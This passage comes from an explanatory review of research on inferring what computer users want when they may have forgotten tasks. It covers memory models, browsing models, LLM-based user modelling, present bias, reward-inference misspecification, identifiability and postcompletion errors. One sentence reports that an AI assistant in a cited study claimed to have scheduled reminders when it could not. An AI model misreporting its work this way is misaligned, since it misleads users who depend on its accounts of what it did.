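| | Time when item is present | Time when item is missing | Looks when item is missing | Inferred chance of recall |
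|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.97 s | 0.49 s | 1.9 | |
| Model without recall | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | About 6 | |
| Model with recall | 0.98 s | 0.57 s | 1.8 | 87% |
| Model with recall and peripheral vision | 1.0 s | 0.64 s | 2.0 | 69% |

All three models in the table include a delay for making the selection. Adding recall reduced the error for missing items from about 0.8 seconds to less than 0.1. The better match to selection times is partly expected, since the researchers fitted the extra parameter to those times. The number of looks is stronger evidence because it came from eye-tracking data they had not used for fitting.

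But the estimate of memory depended on what else the model included. When the researchers gave the simulated user peripheral vision of neighbouring items, the inferred chance of recall dropped from 87% to 69%. Good peripheral vision and good memory both let a person finish after a few looks, so a model that leaves one out will overestimate the other. Similarly, an observer of the Monday user could mistake the effects of a busy week for poor memory.

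The method also gave separate estimates for five people, whose chances of recall ranged from 54% to 76%. The personal models generally predicted each person's times and gaze better than a single model for everyone. However, the comparison seems to have used the same selections for fitting and testing, which favours the personal models.

The researchers in this study knew the participants' goals because they had told them what to find. Spaced-repetition software, which schedules flashcards for review, has the same advantage. It can fit a forgetting curve to a log of right and wrong answers because the learner is trying to answer every card she sees.

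### Links people forget

Web browsing is closer to the subscription example because people choose their own path and often turn back. Models of browsing usually rely on *information scent*, which is how promising a link looks given what the person wants. Fu and Pirolli (2007) built SNIF-ACT, an influential early model that follows scent, and tested it against detailed records of eight people looking for information online. The model uses ACT-R but chooses links without planning beyond the current page.

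*Modeling Trial-and-Error Navigation With a Sequential Decision Model of Information Scent* (Jin, Bai and Oulasvirta, 2026) presents a newer model, in which a simulated user plans several steps ahead and can forget what they have seen. The user can inspect a link, open it or go back a level. They gain 20 points for reaching the target and lose 0.01 points for each step that doesn't reach it. Because inspecting every link takes time, they sometimes open one too early and have to backtrack.

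With the values the researchers settled on, the strength of her memory for a link is

M = 2^(−k/5) × (0.5 + 1.5 × scent + 0.8 × √views + 0.5 × √clicks)

where k is the number of steps since she last saw the link. Its strength therefore halves every five steps, and she forgets it once M falls below 1. If she has looked at a link once without clicking it, and its scent is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, she forgets it on the sixth step. If its scent is 0.2, she forgets it on the fourth. She then has to inspect the link again to find out whether it is worth opening.

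In this model, forgetting depends on relevance to the goal, so what someone revisits could be evidence of what she wants. But the simulated user also returns to links she still remembers when they start to look better than the alternatives. An observer can't tell from a return visit alone whether the user forgot the link or now prefers it.

The model reproduces several findings from earlier experiments. For example, like people, it takes longer to search deeper menus. Its average search grew from 13.5 steps to 25.6 when the researchers rearranged 64 items from a two-level menu into a three-level one. Removing forgetting made the model's overall pattern of results match human data less well, but removing the noise in its judgments of scent worsened the match more.

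This is useful but limited evidence that forgetting helps explain how people browse. Jin and colleagues had tuned the model's parameters to match two of the effects they then used to evaluate it. The tuned formula also gives more weight to looking at a link than to clicking it, which fits poorly with their assumption that clicking strengthens memory more.

They also compared the model with published averages instead of individual people's clicks. They say that no public dataset records the steps people take through hierarchical menus when pursuing known goals, and that individual paths vary too much to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could explain why a particular person turned back.

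### Reading goals from screens

Earlier user models usually covered a single program or task. Large language models have made it possible to interpret almost anything on a person's screen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots, emails and notifications into short statements about a user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, it might infer with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. As new evidence arrives, it looks up related statements and revises them.

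In the main test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged whether a sample of its statements was true. They accepted 76%. Two simpler versions, which couldn't look up earlier statements, scored 73% and 74%, so the full design made no clear difference to accuracy.

The full system produced better confidence scores than a version that revised its statements without looking up related ones. Its *Brier score* was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the other version. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. However, giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the individual confidence figures added little.

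The researchers then ran the system on five people's computers for five days. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements to be true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have been if every statement had been given 50% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues report that the errors came mainly from too little confidence, which they consider safer than too much. Underconfidence is reasonable for an assistant that might act on its guesses, but it makes the confidence scores less useful for deciding between two explanations of someone's behaviour.

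The accuracy figures also combine inferences about goals with much easier ones. Some statements describe a person's job or field of research, and others describe habits or feelings. The results don't show how often the system was right about what someone wanted to do, let alone about a task they had started but not finished.

The system's decay score applies to its own statements, not to the user's memory. When the system searches for relevant statements, it can multiply each one's relevance by exp(−2 × decay × age in days). With a decay score of 0.5, a statement loses more than 99.9% of its relevance in a week. A note that the Monday user was cancelling a subscription could therefore drop out of the search results when she most needed a reminder.

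In one published example, the system noted that the user had not responded to an email from Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, and wrote that this "could suggest that you are not interested." This wording is suitably cautious, but it doesn't mention that the user might have forgotten the email, and the system has no variable that would help it estimate the chance that she had.

The assistant built on this system did sometimes get participants to return to unfinished tasks. One participant had a podcast recommended by an adviser at the top of a to-do list but had never listened to it. The assistant produced an outline that connected the podcast poorly to the participant's work, but seeing it prompted the participant to listen. The nudge was useful, but the task was already on a list, and the participant's account sounds more like procrastination than forgetting.

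About a fifth of the assistant's suggestions in the study were on the right track but failed when it tried to carry them out, and it claimed to have scheduled reminders when it could not. This record of failures is already out of date because newer agents such as dots can finish more tasks. That makes it more important to know which tasks the user still wants done.

### Separating tangled tasks

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different part of the problem, identifying which actions belong to the same task. People switch between tasks, so one task's actions may be scattered across hours of recording. The method uses language models to work out what each click or keystroke did, groups these actions into activities and assigns each activity to a task. It then merges tasks that appear to share an objective, even if long interruptions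 separate them, and describes each task as a hierarchy of objectives and steps.

The researchers tested this on 38 recordings of people at work, each of a known task. They cut the recordings into pieces and shuffled them together, mixing up to 15 tasks at a time. The method's groupings had an average agreement of 0.974 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In a separate test, it recovered 74.9% of the steps people had taken, compared with 30.3% for the best existing method.

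These results are impressive for sorting actions into tasks. Each original recording showed someone carrying out a task from beginning to end, though, and the shuffling created artificial interruptions after which every task resumed. The test therefore included no unfinished tasks like the Monday user's cancellation, which stops after a few clicks.

Jiang and colleagues define an activity as ending when its objective is "achieved, abandoned, or superseded." A forgotten objective doesn't fit any of these well. The user hasn't achieved it or decided against it, and although the phone call took the place of the cancellation, the user may still want to cancel. The method's description of a task covers objectives and the order of steps, but not whether the user still has the objective in mind.

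The method could still help an observer estimate a user's memory bound. By linking the pieces of an interrupted task, it could show how often she returns to things she has left unfinished, and after how long.

### Would a memory model make the goal clearer?

None of these studies compares goal inferences from the same traces with and without a model of the user's memory. The menu study comes closest. It adds recall to a model and tests both versions on the same behaviour, but the researchers already knew what each person was looking for and didn't have to infer it. Zhu and colleagues note that user modelling researchers have paid little attention to memory, although some models of touchscreen use include memory decay.

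A direct test would need traces from people who sometimes leave tasks unfinished, and reliable labels for what they wanted. Researchers could record volunteers' computer use for several weeks and identify tasks that stopped partway, using a method like that of Jiang and colleagues. After a randomly varied delay, they would ask volunteers whether they still wanted to do each task and whether they had thought about it since stopping. The answers would distinguish memory lapses from changes of mind and deliberate postponement.

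Asking about a task would also remind the person of it, so the researchers should ask about each task only once and give the programs only what happened before the question. People may misremember whether they had thought about a task, so the label for a lapse would be less reliable than the label for a wish.

The researchers would then give three programs the same traces:

- One would assume that people remember everything.
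- One would have no theory of memory, but would learn from the time since the last action, the number of earlier visits, interruptions and reminders.
- One would use a memory model, such as ACT-R, with a memory bound estimated for each person.

All three programs should start with the same possible goals and the same information about how people choose. The program without a theory of memory is essential because the music studies show that recency and frequency can easily account for what looks like a success of ACT-R. The researchers should fit all three programs on some people and test them on others, using only each test person's earlier behaviour to estimate their memory bound.

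The programs' probabilities that each person still wanted to finish could then receive a Brier score. In the earlier subscription example, the observer who assumed perfect memory gave a probability of 0.20 that the user still wanted to cancel, and the observer who allowed for forgetting gave 0.61. The better observer depends on how often people in this position really do want to cancel:

| Share who still want to cancel | Brier score assuming perfect memory | Brier score allowing for forgetting |
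|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.33 |

So a memory model could make goal inference worse if it overestimates how often people forget. Even if the true share were 61%, a program could score just as well by learning that figure from other users, without modelling anyone's memory. A memory model would improve on this only if it could identify which people had forgotten, for example from the length of the delay or whether a cue had appeared. It should help most when there is little data about a person, since a program with enough examples could learn those patterns without it.

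An easier first experiment could use Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Each game has a known target, which researchers could hide from two programs that would try to infer it from the first few clicks. One program would model the player as remembering every article she has visited, and the other would model her as gradually forgetting them.

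*Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network* (2026) reports that simply moving towards articles with titles similar to the target does not reproduce how people play, whereas a model based on where players click, with no memory of earlier steps, reproduces part of the pattern. A memory model should therefore have to beat a good model of clicks, since it could beat a bad one just by correcting its errors. The anonymised records also suggest that almost half of players played only once, which leaves little data for estimating a personal memory bound. A game that lasts minutes can show whether people forget pages they have seen, but not whether they forget something they meant to do days earlier.

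## What goes wrong when an observer assumes perfect memory?

An observer who assumes perfect memory tends to underestimate how much people want things, because people who forget do less about their wishes than they otherwise would. More data doesn't remove this bias. It would only help average out errors that vary in direction, such as overestimating what one person wants and underestimating what the next one wants.

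Suppose thousands of subscribers want to cancel as much as the Monday user does, so cancelling has a utility 2 points higher than keeping the subscription. With α at 1, the noisily rational rule gives anyone who thinks of cancelling on a particular evening a 0.88 probability of doing it. If only one in five thinks of it, about 18% cancel. An observer who assumes they all thought of it has to explain the 18% by utility alone, and so estimates the utility of cancelling as 1.5 points lower than that of keeping the subscription. The observer wrongly concludes that these subscribers would rather keep paying, and observing more of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

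This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the user model and how people think. In the example, the whole error ends up in the estimated utility because that is the only thing the observer can adjust. If the model has more adjustable parameters, the observer can also mistake forgetting for randomness, habit, impatience or a dislike of effort.

### Memory and habit mistaken for value

A common way to infer values from repeated choices is to assume that people learn by *reinforcement*. Each action has an estimated value, Q, which changes after every outcome:

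Q ← Q + η × (r − Q)

Here r is the reward and η is the learning rate. If Q is 0.5 and η is 0.1, a failure (r = 0) lowers Q to 0.45 and a success (r = 1) raises it to 0.55. On this account, people often choose an action because they have learned to value it.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested this explanation on seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants saw a series of pictures, such as animals, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each one. They saw each picture about 10 to 15 times and found out after every key press whether they were right.

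In six of the datasets, the number of pictures people had to learn at once, called the *set size*, varied from two to as many as six. People can hold the answers for two pictures in working memory but have trouble holding six, so changing the set size helps separate what they are holding in mind from what they have learned more slowly. People learned small sets almost immediately and large ones gradually.

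The established explanation combines two processes:

P(action) = w × P_memory(action) + (1 − w) × P_slow(action)

Working memory learns an answer in one go but soon loses it, while reinforcement learning is slower but has no capacity limit. The weight on working memory, w, falls as the set size grows.

Collins looked at which mistakes people made. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one she has tried more often. People did this with small sets. With six pictures, they showed no sign of avoiding their earlier mistakes in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, when people chose a wrong key late in learning with large sets, it was one they had previously chosen more often than the other wrong key. Every version of the established model predicted that people would keep avoiding past mistakes even with large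 sets.

A different slow process fitted better in all seven datasets. It strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong, so an error raises the link's strength from 0.5 to 0.55 just as a correct press does. Collins compares this process to a habit. It never learns the right answer on its own, but working memory leads people to press correct keys often enough for the habit to form around them.

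Simulations show why researchers had mistaken this combination of working memory and habit for reinforcement learning. In a simple game with two options, one of which paid off more often, the habit process alone performed at chance. When working memory had half of the influence over choices, the habit process came to favour the better option, much as reinforcement learning would. An observer who saw only that game could conclude that the player had gradually learned what each option was worth, although neither process works that way.

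Independent evidence supports the role of working memory. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues used a language model to evolve short programs that predict people's choices among four keys, each worth a changing number of points. In the programs, the latest reward from a key replaces the previous one, while the values of the other keys drift towards a recent average. This implies that a large reward on the last turn makes people stay, but large rewards on earlier turns make them more likely to switch. The researchers found this pattern in the data, whereas standard reinforcement learning predicts that earlier rewards also make people stay.

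Collins notes that other experiments might still reveal a contribution from learned value. Pressing keys in an experiment is also very different from making decisions about money. But the result is a reason for caution when interpreting interaction traces, which contain many repeated actions. The Monday user opens the streaming service most evenings. An observer could take that as evidence that she values it, when she may just be repeating what she did the evening before.

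### What changes when forgetting is added

Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, measured how much an observer's estimates depend on forgetting. In their game, 29 students played 253 rounds, choosing each time between two rockets from one of two pairs. Each rocket always flew to the same one of two aliens. The aliens gave between one and nine points, and the amount each gave changed slowly over the game. A student who had just done well with one pair could use her knowledge of the routes to reach the same alien with the other.

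The usual model assumes that the value of an option stays fixed in memory until the person chooses it again. Toyama and colleagues let it fade:

Q ← Q + φ × (μ − Q)

Now φ is a forgetting rate per round, and μ is the value someone falls back on when she no longer remembers how good an option was. Adding this forgetting step improved the model for 27 of the 29 students, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. It also changed the description of a typical student.

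| Median estimate | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| How reliably she picks the option she values more | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| How far she uses her knowledge of the routes (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Tendency to repeat her last choice | −0.16 | 0.52 |

When the model leaves out forgetting, the students look about half as consistent, probably because a choice based on a partly forgotten value seems random to an observer who assumes the student remembers it fully. The students also seem to make fuller use of what they know about the routes. The estimate in the last row changes sign, so students who tend to repeat their choices appear to prefer switching.

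Nobody knows these students' true values, so a better fit doesn't guarantee that the new estimates are right. In a simulation, researchers set the true values themselves. In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* (2021), Katahira and Toyama simulated brain scans from two groups of 30 people playing a game for rewards. One group represented patients with depression and forgot quickly, with a φ of 0.4. The other represented healthy people and forgot more slowly, with a φ of 0.05. Katahira and Toyama made the brains of both groups respond equally strongly to a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected.

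When Katahira and Toyama analysed the simulated data with a model that had no forgetting, the patients' responses to reward looked weaker by about one standard deviation. When they added forgetting to the model, the groups no longer differed significantly. A psychiatrist using the first model could have concluded that depression weakens the brain's response to reward, when the simulated patients only had worse memories. Similarly, an observer of computer use who assumed perfect memory could conclude that forgetful subscribers care less about money than others do.

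### Forgetting mistaken for procrastination

Economists face the same difficulty when they study people who put things off. They call the temptation that Evans and colleagues modelled *present bias*, and often represent it with a simpler formula than hyperbolic discounting. This formula multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number, β. If β is 0.8, a $100 benefit tomorrow counts as $80 today, before any ordinary discounting. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

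*On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) combines present bias with forgetting. Each day until a deadline, a person decides whether to do a task that takes effort c now and brings benefit y the next day. The effort may vary from day to day, so she may have a good reason to wait for an easier day. If she remembers the task today, she will still remember it tomorrow with probability ρ. Once she forgets, she can't act unless someone reminds her.

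The model also includes the person's beliefs about herself. A naive procrastinator expects to stop procrastinating tomorrow. People may also overestimate their memories, and Ericson cites two experiments as evidence. In one, people's choices implied that they believed they had at least a 75% chance of remembering to claim a payment, but only about half claimed it. In the other, people expected to claim a rebate about 80% of the time but did so about 30%.

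If the effort is the same every day, someone without present bias does the task at once. A naive procrastinator does it today only if

β × δ × y − c > ρ × β × δ × (δ × y − c)

where δ is the ordinary daily discount factor and she judges her own memory correctly. The left side is what she gains by acting today. The right side is what she expects to gain by leaving it until tomorrow, allowing for the chance that she forgets.

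Ericson shows that a better memory can make a procrastinator worse off. Suppose a task has a benefit of 1 and takes an effort of 0.5, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.99. If ρ, her chance of remembering the task from one day to the next, is below about 0.75, she does it today because she knows she might forget it. With a ρ of 0.7, she does the task on the first day. If ρ rises to 0.9, she feels safe leaving it until tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day. With a deadline on the fifteenth day, she has only a 23% chance of still remembering the task when she finally has to do it.

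For the same reason, expecting a reminder can encourage her to delay, while an unexpected one can only help. A procrastinator may also put off setting a reminder. If a note would be worth 10 points to her and her β is 0.8, she writes it straight away only if it takes less than 8 points of effort. If it takes between 8 and 10, she plans each day to write it the next day. The Monday user's failure to leave herself a note is therefore weak evidence that she didn't care about cancelling.

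### Two wrong estimates of present bias

Ericson (2017) found in a calibration that assuming perfect memory biases estimates of present bias. He traced this to behavior at the deadline, when far fewer people complete the task if they can forget it.

An example from the 2014 version shows how large the distortion can be. The daily effort is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6, ρ is 0.9, and the other numbers are as before. On the first day, about 74% of people without present bias do the task, compared with 19% of naive procrastinators. Extending the calculation to the deadline shows that about 30% of the procrastinators never do it. Of those who reach the last day with the task undone, fewer than 4% do it then. All of them would if they remembered it, because even with a β of 0.8 the benefit outweighs the effort.

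Suppose an observer knows the costs and benefits and that these people are naive, but assumes that their memory is perfect and that they expect it to stay that way.

| Behaviour the observer tries to explain | Inferred β | True β |
|---|---|---|
| 19% act on the first day | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Under 4% of those remaining act on the last day | 0.41 | 0.80 |

On the first day, some people act because they know they might forget. An observer who assumes perfect memory misses this reason and concludes that they have almost no present bias. On the last day, most people who still haven't acted have forgotten, and the observer can only explain their inaction by inferring that they care very little about tomorrow. Ignoring forgetting can therefore push an estimate in either direction, depending on which days the data come from.

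A streaming subscription has no deadline, so an observer of the Monday user would never see the last-day pattern, the clearest sign that something is wrong. Adding forgetting to the model wouldn't be enough to determine β, because the estimate also depends on what the observer assumes about effort. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) gives an example in which someone without present bias and someone with a β of 0.7 finish a task at almost the same times, because the effort it takes varies differently for each of them.

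### How accurate does a user model have to be?

No user model will ever match a person exactly, so it matters whether small mismatches cause small errors or large ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for programs that infer a *reward function*, a set of numbers describing what a person is trying to achieve. They measured the mismatch as

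D = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the real probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability the observer's model gives it. D is zero if the two agree about every action.

Hong and colleagues first show that an observer whose model of a person is nearly correct can still get that person's wishes badly wrong. In any task where actions can vary continuously, such as steering, and for any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who is as close as they like to the observer's model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred wishes is more than half of the largest possible. However, this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the record, and Hong and colleagues think that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

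The second result is more reassuring:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / k) × average D

Here k measures how sharply action probabilities respond to changes in the reward. Halving the mismatch also halves the largest error that the formula allows. Small mismatches did not produce large errors in simulations or in a spacecraft-landing game, including in some tests with data from real players.

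Hong and colleagues analyse two specific biases, shortsightedness and false beliefs about how the world works, and their guarantee does not seem to extend to forgetting. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward changes. For the subscribers at the start of this section, the probability of doing nothing can't fall below 0.8 however much they want to cancel, because four in five of them never think of it. As the wish to cancel gets stronger, the logarithm of that probability levels off instead of falling ever faster, so the condition fails. The mismatch D is also sizeable, at about 1.3 for these subscribers, because the perfect-memory model gives a probability of only 0.12 to what 82% of them do.

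In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring her behaviour and relying on the prior. But an observer who knows the bias can sometimes learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. They modelled bias by altering the equation for weighing future outcomes, so their experiments don't test forgetting, but the second finding could still apply to it. Someone who knows she forgets may give the observer extra evidence of what she wants by leaving a tab open or emailing herself a link, which a person with a perfect memory would have no reason to do.

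### What language models expect of people

Assistants such as dots and Muse rely on language models, which have no explicit user model to inspect, so researchers have to test the language models to find out their assumptions about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models to predict how people would choose between gambles. The predicted choices followed *expected value*, the average payout of each gamble, more closely than people's real choices did.

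Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The experiment also provides little evidence about memory, because a person choosing between two described gambles has all the relevant information in front of her. A language model could overestimate how well people calculate and still estimate realistically how often they forget, since people often write about forgetting.

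The test described earlier, in which volunteers report whether they still want to finish their abandoned tasks, could include a language model as a fourth program. Until someone tries this, the main hints about whether language models account for forgetting come from single examples. The screen-reading system, for instance, took an unanswered email as a possible sign of lack of interest and didn't mention forgetting.

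### Excusing too much

A model that includes forgetting can also be wrong, and the damage depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates forgetting. In the earlier subscriber example, cancelling has a utility of 2, and one in five subscribers thinks of it on a given evening. The table shows what an observer infers when 18% of them cancel.

| Share the observer assumes had it in mind | Inferred utility of cancelling |
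|---|---|
| 100% (perfect memory) | −1.5 |
| 50% | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 |
| 20% (correct) | 2.0 |
| 18% | 3.8 |

A rough allowance for forgetting is better than none here, as long as it isn't too large. At 30%, the observer underestimates how much these people want to cancel, but still correctly infers that they do. An error of only two percentage points in the other direction almost doubles the estimate, because the observer must then conclude that nearly everyone who supposedly remembered cancelled.

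The results of Toyama and colleagues also suggest that an imperfect model of forgetting can be useful. A model in which the value of forgotten options faded to zero predicted the students' choices less well than one in which it faded to a middling value, but better than one with no forgetting. However, the comparison tested only predictions of choices, not inferences about the wishes behind them.

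If people have good memories, an observer who allows for forgetting can infer the opposite of what they want. Suppose another group of subscribers would rather keep the service, so that cancelling has a utility of −1, and all of them have the option of cancelling in mind. Under the noisily rational rule, 27% cancel anyway. An observer who assumes perfect memory correctly infers the utility of −1 from that rate. An observer who assumes that only 30% were thinking about cancelling concludes that almost everyone who remembered chose to cancel, and estimates the utility at 2.2.

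Time may not correct the mistake. Suppose the observer who began with a probability of 0.7 that the Monday user wanted to cancel is sure she had a 0.9 chance of forgetting for good. That probability is 0.69 after one week without a visit and 0.72 after four. It rises slightly as she stays away because someone who wanted to keep the subscription would occasionally have returned to check on it. If she decided on Monday evening to keep it, this observer will never learn that from her inaction.

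*A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2023) gives a similar example with deadlines. Its simulated people have to complete a task, such as paying a parking ticket, and face a further penalty of 20 for each of three deadlines they miss. In the basic version, they have perfect memories and no present bias, and the effort of doing the task averages about 735 across all days, so they wait for an unusually easy day.

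Heffetz and colleagues then tried to reproduce the same behaviour with a model in which 30% of people have already forgotten on the first day and others forget later. To match the timing as closely as possible, they had to cut the average effort to about 350. An observer who wrongly assumed this much forgetting would therefore underestimate the effort the task took by more than half. They think forgetting may be easier to distinguish from effort than present bias is, because forgetting can produce patterns that their model can't produce without it. But they suspect that the records available in practice rarely vary enough to tell forgetting and effort apart.

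## Can behaviour show whether an omission was a lapse or a choice?

Someone who wants to cancel a subscription but rarely thinks of it can leave the same record as someone who wants to keep it. In the running example, a user who wants to cancel and remembers goes back to the site within a week with probability 0.9, and a user who wants to keep the subscription goes back with probability 0.05. If a user who wants to cancel has a 1 in 18 chance of thinking of it each week, her chance of going back in any given week is 0.9/18, which is also 0.05. As long as neither user goes back, watching them for a year distinguishes them no better than watching them for a week.

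*Identifiability* is whether an unlimited amount of the same kind of data could single out one explanation. Here it couldn't, so the observer needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption about how people behave.

If the aim were only to predict visits, it wouldn't matter which explanation was right. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that preferences differ from ordinary scientific theories, which are interchangeable in practice if they always make the same predictions. Two accounts of what someone wants can predict the same behaviour and still imply opposite ways of helping her.

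### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep the problem goes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and memory failures. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation fits her behaviour if

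p(R) = π

An observer who knows a person's policy π completely knows how she would act in any situation, but still can't rule out any reward function. For each possible reward function, there is some planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

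- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst action available.

If the Monday user always wants exactly what she does, then she wanted to click three times and leave the last page unconfirmed, and lapses are impossible. "She wants to cancel but forgot" is a longer explanation, because it has to specify when her memory fails. Another explanation of about the same length as that one is that she wants the opposite and her planner reverses her wants before acting on them.

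Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than absurd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail and because people often disagree about what is rational. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. But the mirror image alone shows that simplicity can't distinguish a wish from its opposite.

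More ordinary models have the same problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who learns by experience which of several options tend to succeed, while an observer sees only her choices. A user who overlooks half of her successes behaves exactly like an accurate user whose options all succeed half as often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can distinguish these two users better than guessing.

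Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who compare two options. The log odds of their choice are

η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better one option is, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default tendency. If people split evenly, the options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. More choices of the same kind don't separate the three numbers. For the subscription, η would be the tendency to do nothing.

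### Assumptions that narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these from behaviour alone, but people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of them.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually make strong assumptions of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists extra environments among the remedies. These remedies work only if the observer already knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that when the planner is unknown,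 watching someone in many more situations may not help. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning the planner, either by assuming that people are close to rational or by first watching them do tasks whose goals are known.

An observer of the Monday user would need to assume only that her wish stays the same for a few weeks, that she usually acts on it when she has it in mind, and that delays, interruptions and cues affect her memory in the ways psychologists have measured.

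It also helps to know how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent and think his hand is better. The call looks the same either way, but if we could read her reasoning as a program, we would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from his manner. Nobody can read a person's reasoning this directly, though eye movements give some evidence of it.

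### Errors at the last step

People often forget the final step of a task once they have achieved its main purpose. They leave the original in the photocopier, or send an email without its attachment. Psychologists call this a *postcompletion error*. In 1997, Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair explained it with a theory of activation like ACT-R's. The main goal keeps the remaining steps active, so once the person achieves it, the last step loses activation and may fall below the threshold. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) mentions a train crash that killed nine people in 2005 after a crew finished track repairs and forgot to set a switch back.

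Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008), in *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements*, produced these errors in the laboratory by having 38 students fill orders for ships on a computer. Near the end, the students saw a message that their order had gone through, but they still had to click a button marked "complete contract". They missed this step 2.6% of the time without an interruption, and 51.3% of the time when they were interrupted just before it with 15 seconds of mental arithmetic.

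This difference is hard to explain except by forgetting. Adding up numbers gave the students no reason to care less about the order, and they almost always finished when nobody interrupted them. Omissions that cluster after interruptions in a person's interaction trace are a similar sign of lapses, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment because real interruptions aren't random. A phone call may bring news of something more important and lead the person to deliberately drop what she was doing.

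Ratwani and colleagues also used the students' eye movements to predict errors. Each additional *fixation*, or pause of the gaze, nearly doubled the odds of an error, and looking at the correct button reduced those odds by a factor of about 300. Ratwani and Trafton then applied the same formula to new students, flagging an error whenever its estimated probability reached 75%.

| Task | Errors flagged | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
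|---|---|---|
| Ordering ships | 15 of 18 | 11 of 208 |
| Trading stocks | 25 of 27 | 37 of 365 |

The formula caught most errors even on a task the researchers had not designed it for. But errors were rare, so 37 of the 62 warnings on the stock task would have been false alarms.

In a final experiment, the software analysed eye movements as people worked and showed a red arrow when an error seemed likely. The 15 students with this system missed 1.7% of last steps, compared with 9.4% for 15 students without it.

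All these students were told to finish the order. Someone who had decided not to finish would probably ignore the button too, so her eye movements might look like those of someone who had forgotten it. The eye-movement formula therefore predicts omissions well but doesn't show that they are lapses. The same caution applies to newer systems such as TRAFA, which Jabbari, Bock and colleagues (2026) built to warn people before they make errors in procedural tasks.

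### What people put right

A person's own words and later actions sometimes show whether an omission was a lapse or a choice. If she writes "I've attached the report" but sends no file, and then sends the file two minutes later, she almost certainly meant to include it the first time.

Corrections can show where people go wrong. In a 2009 experiment by David Akers and colleagues, 35 people used SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. The moments when they undid or erased something revealed over 90% of the severe usability problems the study found. But undoing is better evidence of slips and mistakes than of lapses, because a person can't undo a step she never took. A lapse usually shows up as a late addition, like the second email.

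An observer learns less from the absence of a correction than from a correction. Suppose half of all missing attachments are lapses, and within a day people correct 60% of the lapses and reverse 2% of the deliberate omissions. A correction then raises the probability of a lapse from 0.5 to 0.97, but a day without one lowers it only to 0.29, because many people haven't noticed their lapse. A program that learned about lapses only from corrections would learn only about the ones people notice, and might never detect others, such as the forgotten subscription.

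Late corrections are also harder to interpret. If the Monday user cancels three months later, she may have only then remembered to do it, or she may have only then decided she no longer wanted the service.

### When the card expires

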